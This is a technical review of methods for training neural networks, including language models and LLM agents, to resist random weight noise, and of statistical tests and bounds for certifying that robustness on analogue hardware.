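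The TRICE training method adds right-censored Gaussian noise to the weights rather than optimising the percentile directly. Censoring replaces every noise value above a cut-off with the cut-off itself. For example, if the Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.2, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.2, while a value of −0.25 stays the same. About 2.3% of the values then equal the cut-off. Truncation would instead discard those values and draw new ones.

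Qin and colleagues argue, from an approximation of the loss and its gradient, that the Gaussian tails can dominate training without improving the percentile much. A calculation for one weight illustrates how the tails can dominate. If the loss rises with the square of the error, errors more than two standard deviations above zero make up 2.3% of draws but contribute 13% of the average rise. If the loss rises with the fourth power, they contribute 27%. Reducing these errors may not improve the percentile much because percentile performance at k = 1 counts a device in the worst 1% the same whether its accuracy is 50% or 5%.

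When a network has many weights, censoring slightly weakens the noise in every simulated device rather than just removing the bad devices from training. In a network with 11 million weights, a cut-off at two standard deviations changes about 250,000 weights in every draw. Censoring on one side also gives the noise a negative mean. The shift is only 0.0085σ with a cut-off at 2σ, but 0.083σ with a cut-off at σ.

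Qin and colleagues report that TRICE consistently improves percentile performance across models and noise levels without extra hardware. Their 2026 summary of the 2023 method gives no accuracy figures or cut-off, so it doesn't show how large the gain is. TRICE softens the worst draws, which seems to conflict with CVaR training's focus on them. However, Robey and colleagues also found that, with input noise, putting less emphasis on the very worst draws worked better.

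### Penalties that draw no noise

The gradient penalty of Zhou and colleagues requires the correct output values. They tested it by adding noise to the weights of networks that store photographs and other signals, and measured the quality of the reconstructed signal by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB increase means a tenfold reduction in mean squared error.

With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.001, the penalty improved three photographs by 1.8 to 2.1 dB over ordinary training, cutting the squared error by roughly a third. The paper's largest gains for the same photographs, 2.2 to 3.0 dB, are over the weakest rival method. When the noise instead set 0.1% of the weights to zero, the gains over ordinary training were 2.9 to 5.1 dB.

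The headline gain of 7.5 dB, which makes the squared error 5.6 times smaller, was on a medical CT image. Without noise, the same method did 2.82 dB worse than ordinary training on that image. On audio, it gained at most 2.93 dB with noise and lost 8.04 dB without it, a loss that makes the squared error more than six times as large. Such a penalty therefore makes sense only if the stored weights are certain to be noisy.

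Training with noise on the weights, the counterpart of RWP, did worse than ordinary training on all three photographs under Gaussian noise. On the first, it reached 15.26 dB, compared with 15.73 dB for ordinary training and 17.64 dB for the gradient penalty. This is some evidence that penalising sensitivity can succeed where averaging the noisy loss fails. However, the results don't include the spread over repeated runs, and the best λ varied between photographs. The scores in the main comparison match those from a separate test at λ = 0.1 for two photographs and at λ = 0.5 for the third.

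Jin and colleagues tested their S2O penalty with attacks on the input, not with noise on the weights. They report improvements for several kinds of network, including vision transformers, and when the penalty is combined with other adversarial training methods. These results don't show whether the penalty makes predictions more stable when the weights change.

### Noise inside language models

Pandey and colleagues add Gaussian noise to a language model's attention scores, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. These scores are inputs to a softmax inside the network, not class logits. Training minimises the average loss under this noise, so it needs labels, and it does not include a tolerance.

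The noise is strongest where the softmax is most sensitive. If the attention probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the squared Frobenius norm of the softmax's Jacobian is

Σpᵢ² − 2Σpᵢ³ + (Σpᵢ²)²

and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the norm. The norm is zero if all the attention goes to one token, 0.5 if two tokens share it equally and 0.3 if ten do.

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned two language models of about 3 billion weights, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, with and without this noise. They then compressed the models with three quantisation methods at four levels of precision, which gives 24 comparisons. Average accuracy on a set of benchmarks rose in 20 of them, usually by less than one point. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved in 15 and worsened in 8, including all four levels for Llama with the SpinQuant method. The largest improvement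 in perplexity, from 8,121 to 3,281, was in a Qwen model that was practically useless with or without the noise.

Reported gains were much larger for an image classifier, at up to 37% with one method of 4-bit quantisation. When training simulated the rounding, the best noise level increased the classifier's accuracy only from 30.31% to 31.37%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the model and the quantisation method. The results don't include how often individual predictions changed.

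### Noise on an agent's policy

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, study language model agents, which act in several steps, such as searching a web shop and then buying a product. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. One early mistake can ruin the task, so small changes in the policy may matter more than they would for a model that gives a single answer.

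Their definition of robustness requires that, with probability at least 1 − β over the noise, the agent's return (its total reward) is no more than ε below its average return under noise. Because the baseline is this average rather than the trained agent's return without noise, an agent that succeeds without noise but earns nothing under every noise draw would satisfy the definition with ε = 0.

Wang and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to find when a training step improves the agent under most noise draws. To guarantee this for 95% of draws, the average improvement must be at least 4.4 times its standard deviation, or 1.6 times if the improvements are Gaussian. Their practical algorithm, SPrPO, uses this analysis only as a guide and doesn't penalise the probability that noise changes the network's predictions. It maximises a standard reinforcement-learning objective under noise and adds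 less noise to sensitive parts of the network.

The noise multiplies the values of hidden channels in each feed-forward block by 1 + ξ. This is equivalent to proportional weight noise in which all the weights in a column share the same ξ. Wang and colleagues also tried applying noise to the parameters themselves during training, but training collapsed.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights, was trained and then tested on 500 shopping tasks. The table gives its average success rate over three training runs.

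| Training | Unchanged | Channel noise, σ = 0.20 | 20% of channels removed | 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0% | 18.7% | 2.3% | 45.2% |
| Equal noise on all channels | 50.6% | 17.9% | 0.3% | 39.8% |
| SAM on channels | 52.3% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 34.9% |
| SPrPO | 60.0% | 30.1% | 12.4% | 55.7% |

Equal noise and SAM were worse than ordinary training in every column, so adding a perturbation during training does not guarantee robustness. SPrPO was better in every column, but its success rate still halved under channel noise. With 4-bit weights, the success rates of all the methods fell below 10%.

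The damage also depends on the task. On a set of simulated household tasks, 6-bit weights reduced the ordinary agent's success rate only from 87.6% to 87.0%, while the channel noise reduced it to 65.0%. Resistance to one kind of weight change is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

### Earlier work and accuracy without noise

Murray and Edwards linked training with weight noise to better fault tolerance in 1994. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* cites a 1996 paper by An as early work on weight noise as a regulariser. In 2021 Tsai and colleagues reported that their worst-case margin loss improved performance on new data and robustness to weight changes.

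Much of the later research used weight noise during training to improve accuracy when the network is tested without noise. In 2024 Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reached 77.15% accuracy with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and 76.77% with random weight perturbation (RWP). Combining the noisy loss with the noise-free loss raised RWP's accuracy to 77.82%, and also using past gradients to shape the noise raised it to 78.04%.

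Apart from an overall factor, any weighted sum of the two losses equals L(w) plus a multiple of E[L(w + ξ)] − L(w), the average rise in the loss when noise is added to the weights. The combined loss therefore penalises the mean change in a loss that depends on labels, rather than a change in the network's predictions.

*Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (Han, Kleesiek and Kamp, 2026) tested whether the direction of SAM's weight perturbation matters by replacing it with a random perturbation of the same length while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images without noise was 80.5% with SAM's perturbation, 76.5% with the random one and 76.7% with ordinary training.

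Random noise did help when it was much larger. With σ = 0.075 on every weight, which gives a noise vector about 250 units long for 11 million weights, accuracy reached 80.1%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training with the same settings. A fair comparison between random and worst-case training therefore requires tuning the strength of each separately. Han and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under weight noise, so their experiment doesn't show which network would be more stable.

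### Comparisons at equal compute

None of these studies compares a penalty on the probability of a changed prediction with a penalty on the average change at equal compute. Their comparisons often vary the amount of computation along with the objective, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. On the shopping tasks, SPrPO and ordinary training both ran for 200 steps, but a step took 197 seconds with SPrPO and 111 seconds with ordinary training. Ordinary training could have run for more than 350 steps in the same time. Li and colleagues' combined loss needs two gradients per step. A program can compute these in parallel on different batches of data, in which case the network also trains on twice as many images per step.

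The missing comparison between a hinge on D and the squared change D² would be simple to set up. Both penalties need one run with the trained weights and one with noisy weights, and calculating either from the two outputs takes almost no time. A developer could train the same network with each penalty, keeping the noise draws and number of steps the same, and then compare the measured probability that noise changes a prediction at equal noise-free accuracy to see whether the hinge is worth using.

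The comparison should also count the computation spent on tuning. Both penalties need a value for λ, and the hinge also needs a width. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* tried nine settings for each method at σ = 0.07 when searching for a rising schedule. RWP's accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 65.6% across those settings, and the worst setting did no better than constant noise matched to the test.

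## Checking the trained network and the limits of the guarantee

After training, the developer no longer needs a gradient, so they can estimate the change probability by counting how often random weight noise changes the network's predictions. This count gives an exact confidence limit on the probability, but only for the inputs and the noise that the developer tests.

### Counting changes in fresh draws

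The program fixes the weights w, draws n new noise vectors for one input and counts the number k of draws in which the prediction change D exceeds the tolerance τ. The draws are independent and D exceeds τ with the same unknown probability p in each, so k has a binomial distribution and k/n estimates p. To account for sampling error, the program also computes the Clopper–Pearson upper limit u, the probability of exceedance at which a count of k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For any network and any distribution of D, u falls below p in at most 5% of repeated experiments. For 14 exceedances in 200 draws, the estimate is 7% and the upper limit is about 10.7%.

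If no draw exceeds τ, the limit solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Showing that p is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 draws without a single exceedance. One exceedance raises the limit to 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n, so the same claim would then need about 47,000 or 63,000 draws.

A network passes reliably only if its exceedance probability is well below the limit. If that probability is 1 in 20,000, a test with 30,000 draws has no exceedance only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, this rises to 74%.

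The developer should choose n beforehand and test only one network. If 20 networks all have a change probability just above 1 in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes. Adding draws until the result looks good also makes a wrong pass more likely. *PRoA* (2022), a method for random changes to the input, sets the number of draws during the test. Its procedure is inspired by concentration inequalities that stay valid when the number is chosen this way.

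Approximate limits are risky when k is small. The usual normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to k/n, which gives a limit of zero when k is zero. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) recommend the exact binomial test even over the Agresti–Coull approximation, which is better than the normal one, but their example doesn't support the recommendation. With 2 failures in 30 draws, the exact test finds no evidence that the failure probability is below 1%. They read the Agresti–Coull lower limit of 1.5% as evidence that the probability is below 1%, but it is evidence that the probability is above 1%, so the two methods agree. There is still little reason to approximate, because the exact limit takes no noticeable extra computation.

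Mu and Lim also point out that Robey and colleagues used only 100 perturbations per image to check whether a network was correct on at least 99% of them. An image with a true failure rate of 3% has at most one failure, and so passes the check, about 19% of the time.

### From one input to a test set

To estimate the average change probability over new inputs, the program can pair each noise draw with a different, randomly chosen input. This keeps the comparisons independent, so the same limit applies. Reusing each draw on several inputs takes less work but gives weaker evidence. For example, applying 300 draws to 100 photographs gives 30,000 comparisons. But if 1% of possible draws change the predictions for every photograph, there is a 5% chance that none of the 300 draws does so. Finding no changes therefore can't rule out an average of 1%, let alone 0.01%.

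Making a claim about every one of many inputs requires stricter limits. To have 95% confidence that the limits for 5,000 inputs all hold, each limit may have only a 0.001% chance of failing. If n draws produce no exceedance, the limit is then 11.5/n instead of 3/n, and showing that the probability is below 1% takes 1,146 draws without an exceedance instead of 299. The same draws can be used for all the inputs, because adding up the failure probabilities doesn't require independence.

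A low training penalty can't replace this test, because the penalty covers only the training inputs and some surrogates can be lower than the probability they replace. Even a valid bound such as E[D²]/τ² is guaranteed only with the true average, and a sample can miss the draws that dominate that average. Suppose noise changes an output by 100τ in 0.1% of draws and not at all in the rest. The true bound is 10, but there is an 82% chance that 200 draws contain no change, which makes the estimated bound zero. In that case, the upper limit from the count is 1.5%, which is correct because the true probability is 0.1%.

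### Chernoff bounds computed from samples

Some researchers claim much smaller probabilities than 3/n. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) certifies image classifiers against random rotations, brightness changes and other transformations. For each image, it computes d, half the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and Z, the largest change in any class probability under a random transformation. As with logits, the label can't change if Z is below d. The method would work the same way with weight noise.

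The program estimates the Chernoff bound E[exp(tZ)]/exp(td) from 200 transformed copies of an image, for 500 values of t, and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. With these 6,000 copies per image, Pautov and colleagues certify 64.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Certifying the same probability by counting failures alone would require about 30 billion copies per image.

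Whether the computed bound is itself reliable depends on the coefficient of variation of exp(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. Their theorem limits the probability that the computed value falls below the true Chernoff bound to

( 1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/C²) )ᵏ

where C is the coefficient of variation, n is 200, k is 30 and δ is 0.9. If C is 1, as they assume, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The theorem also requires a value of t fixed in advance, whereas the program chooses the best of 500 on the same copies.

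A rare, large change breaks the assumption about C. Suppose d is 0.2 and one transformation in 10,000 changes a class probability by 0.5, while the others change nothing. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 copies includes that transformation. The computed bound is then practically zero, although the label may change with probability 0.01%. For large t, C is about 100 and the theorem's failure probability can be as high as 99.4%, so it offers no protection. The binomial limit from the same copies is 0.05%.

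Pautov and colleagues say their method needs fewer samples than Clopper–Pearson because it uses the size of each change. However, we can't infer anything about changes larger than those sampled without an assumption about the tail of the distribution. At 95% confidence, no method based only on n draws can guarantee an upper limit on the probability of a large change below about 3/n for every possible distribution, because an event with probability 3/n has about a 5% chance of never appearing in n draws.

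The paper also tests each image on a regular grid of transformations. In 2 of 36 comparisons, the method certified more images at 10⁻¹⁰ than the network classified correctly on the whole grid, so at least three certified images were misclassified at some point on the grid. This isn't a strict contradiction, but it is a warning sign, because the failures would have to occupy an extremely small region.

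*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) reuses this bound and adds a procedure for estimating the coefficient of variation. Any estimate based on draws can miss the same rare event. In contrast, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson, 2020) derives a bound for arbitrary input noise and gives a number of samples sufficient for it to hold with overwhelming probability.

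### AIST's estimator for weight noise

*WP-GEB-Estimator* (2024), a free program from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), applies such statistics to weights. It estimates upper limits on two quantities. The weight-perturbed generalisation error is the average probability of a wrong prediction over new inputs and random weight noise. The corresponding risk is the share of inputs on which that probability exceeds a threshold, such as 1%. The noise in each weight is uniform between −α and α times the weight, where α is the noise ratio.

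The program first searches for harmful weight changes on each test input by following the gradient of the loss. It then measures the error rate under random draws and calculates the limits. AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2024) gives the formulas. The limit on the average error includes one correction for the limited number of noise draws and another for the limited number of test inputs. With 1,215 draws, 5,000 images and 90% confidence, a measured error rate of 2% gives an upper limit of about 4.4%. The calculation treats the error rate of the whole test set under one draw as a single observation, so it doesn't wrongly count every comparison as independent.

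The risk calculation uses the same 1,215 draws. An image counts as risky if any draw, or the search, produces a wrong prediction. For all the other images together, the draws show with 95% confidence that the probability of an error is at most 1%. AIST's formula is slightly more conservative than an exact binomial calculation, which would need only the 1,146 draws found earlier.

Both quantities concern wrong predictions rather than changed ones, so the program needs labels. If the developer used the network's own noise-free predictions as labels, the same formulas would bound the average flip probability, and unlabelled inputs would be enough.

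AIST also compared its risk estimates for three small networks with limits from the worst-case theorem of Tsai and colleagues. The theorem holds with certainty and allows no harmful weight changes, but it gave higher error limits and depends strongly on the network's architecture.

### Why noise doesn't make proofs easy

A developer might prefer a proof to a statistical limit. An exact verifier for a ReLU network either proves that the output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a given box, or finds an input whose output exceeds it. This problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast general method for it would also quickly solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But the hard cases might depend on coincidences between weights that random noise would destroy.

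*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that noise doesn't remove the difficulty of exact verification in general. An adversary chooses a network, independent Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias, and the results are clipped to between −2 and 2 and rounded. No verifier that is always correct can have a polynomial average running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most researchers doubt. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, with σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) and original weights between −1 and 1.

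The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network, using four ReLUs per clause. A clause holds if at least one of its three conditions does. The network's highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. It is NP-hard to tell formulas in which all clauses can hold at once from those in which at least a tenth must fail. The highest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a gap of m/60 on each side. On average, the noise moves the output by less than 0.01m, whatever the input. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the formulas in the proof. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem of telling the two kinds of formula apart.

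The theorem concerns networks built to be hard to analyse exactly. Soltanalian notes that fast exact methods remain possible for networks with few inputs, few ReLUs that can switch, special architectures or margins created by training. The theorem also does not limit sampling, because 30,000 draws give the same confidence limit for one input whatever the network's size. *BaB-prob* (2025), which handles Gaussian input noise, falls between exact methods and sampling. It divides the problem according to which ReLUs are on, estimates probabilities by sampling and attaches a statistical confidence level to its decision.

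The hardness result comes from a technical report whose sole author, Soltanalian, acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. Numerical checks on 18 small networks confirmed the formula for the highest output, but they can't test the claim about running time.

### Deliberate weight changes

Random noise is a weak test of robustness to deliberate weight changes, and it gets weaker as the number of weights grows. In a linear model with d weights and output gradient g, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per weight has a typical length of σ√d and changes the output with a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. A change of the same length in the direction of g moves the output by σ√d·‖g‖, which is √d times that standard deviation, or 1,000 times for a model with a million weights.

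Suppose a model with a million weights has a change probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, so τ is 3.9 standard deviations of the output change. An attacker can reach τ with a weight change of length 3.9σ, about 0.4% of the typical length of the noise. Random testing won't find anything close to the worst direction, because the probability that a draw has even 1% of the worst effect possible at its length is about 10⁻²³.

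Measurements on deep networks also show a large gap. AIST tested a handwritten-digit classifier with 121,930 weights and biases. Under random noise, the limit on its average error began to rise at a noise ratio of about 1, where each weight can vary between zero and twice its value. Under the gradient search, the limit on its risk began to rise at a ratio of 0.01. Another classifier was clearly less robust to random noise, but the two hardly differed under the search, so a ranking by robustness to random noise may not hold for attacks.

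*Estimating Generalization Error Bounds for Worst Weight-Perturbed Neural Classifiers* (Isobe, 2024) combines random draws with the search because random draws generally miss the worst changes. A later poster on larger networks, *敵対的摂動に対するニューラル分類器の確率的安全性保証* (probabilistic safety certification of neural classifiers against adversarial perturbations; Isobe, 2025), estimates that random draws alone might need 10 billion samples or more. For NASNet-Large, an image classifier, the measured risk on 1,000 photographs was 31.8% at a noise ratio of only 0.0003. That figure includes photographs that the network misclassified without noise. The upper limit for new photographs was 35.7% at 90% confidence. A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, so when the search finds none for a photograph, the program uses the limit from random draws.

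### When the noise model is wrong

The binomial limit holds for the noise that the program draws, which may differ from the noise on the device. The table shows an example for a linear model with 10,000 weights and inputs that all equal 1. The tolerance is set so that the change probability is 0.01% under independent Gaussian noise, and the table gives the true probability if the device's noise differs from this.

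| Noise on the device | Change probability |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.01% |
| σ is 20% higher | 0.12% |
| σ is twice as high | 5.2% |
| A random 5% of weights have three times the σ | 0.10% |
| A random 5% of chips have three times the σ on every weight | 1.0% |
| Every pair of errors has a correlation of 1% | 70% |

Heavy tails matter much more when the large errors occur together on a few bad chips than when they are scattered over the weights, because scattered errors average out. The fourth and fifth rows compare these two cases, with the same distribution for the error in any single weight. The scattered errors raise the output's standard deviation by only 18%.

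Even a small correlation has a large effect here because the shared part of the errors adds up across all the weights. A correlation of 1% multiplies the output's standard deviation by ten, yet a developer who measured only pairs of cells could easily overlook a correlation this small. But the effect depends on the inputs. If half of them were 1 and half were −1, the shared errors would cancel.

The developer can repeat the test with a higher σ, with correlated noise and with errors measured on real devices, and state the noise model next to each limit. Once a chip is finished, the developer can also test it directly. In *RACE-AIMC*, Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026) do this in simulations of analogue chips whose errors persist from one input to the next and include stuck cells. Their system accepts a chip's answer only if its margin is above a threshold, and passes the other inputs to a digital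 processor. They set the threshold on one set of images, then use 5,000 new images to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate among accepted answers.

In five runs with a target of at most 10% errors, the 95% confidence limits on the error rate averaged 7.8%, and the chip answered about 71% of the inputs. Each limit holds separately with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all five hold at once is only guaranteed to be at least 75%. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden had set the threshold for these runs using a stricter target of 8%. When they set it for 10%, only three of the five runs passed the final test.

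A developer who tests the chip itself does not need a model of its programming errors, but the result applies only to that chip in its present state. The developer has to repeat the test if the conductances drift, the temperature changes or the chip starts to receive different kinds of input.
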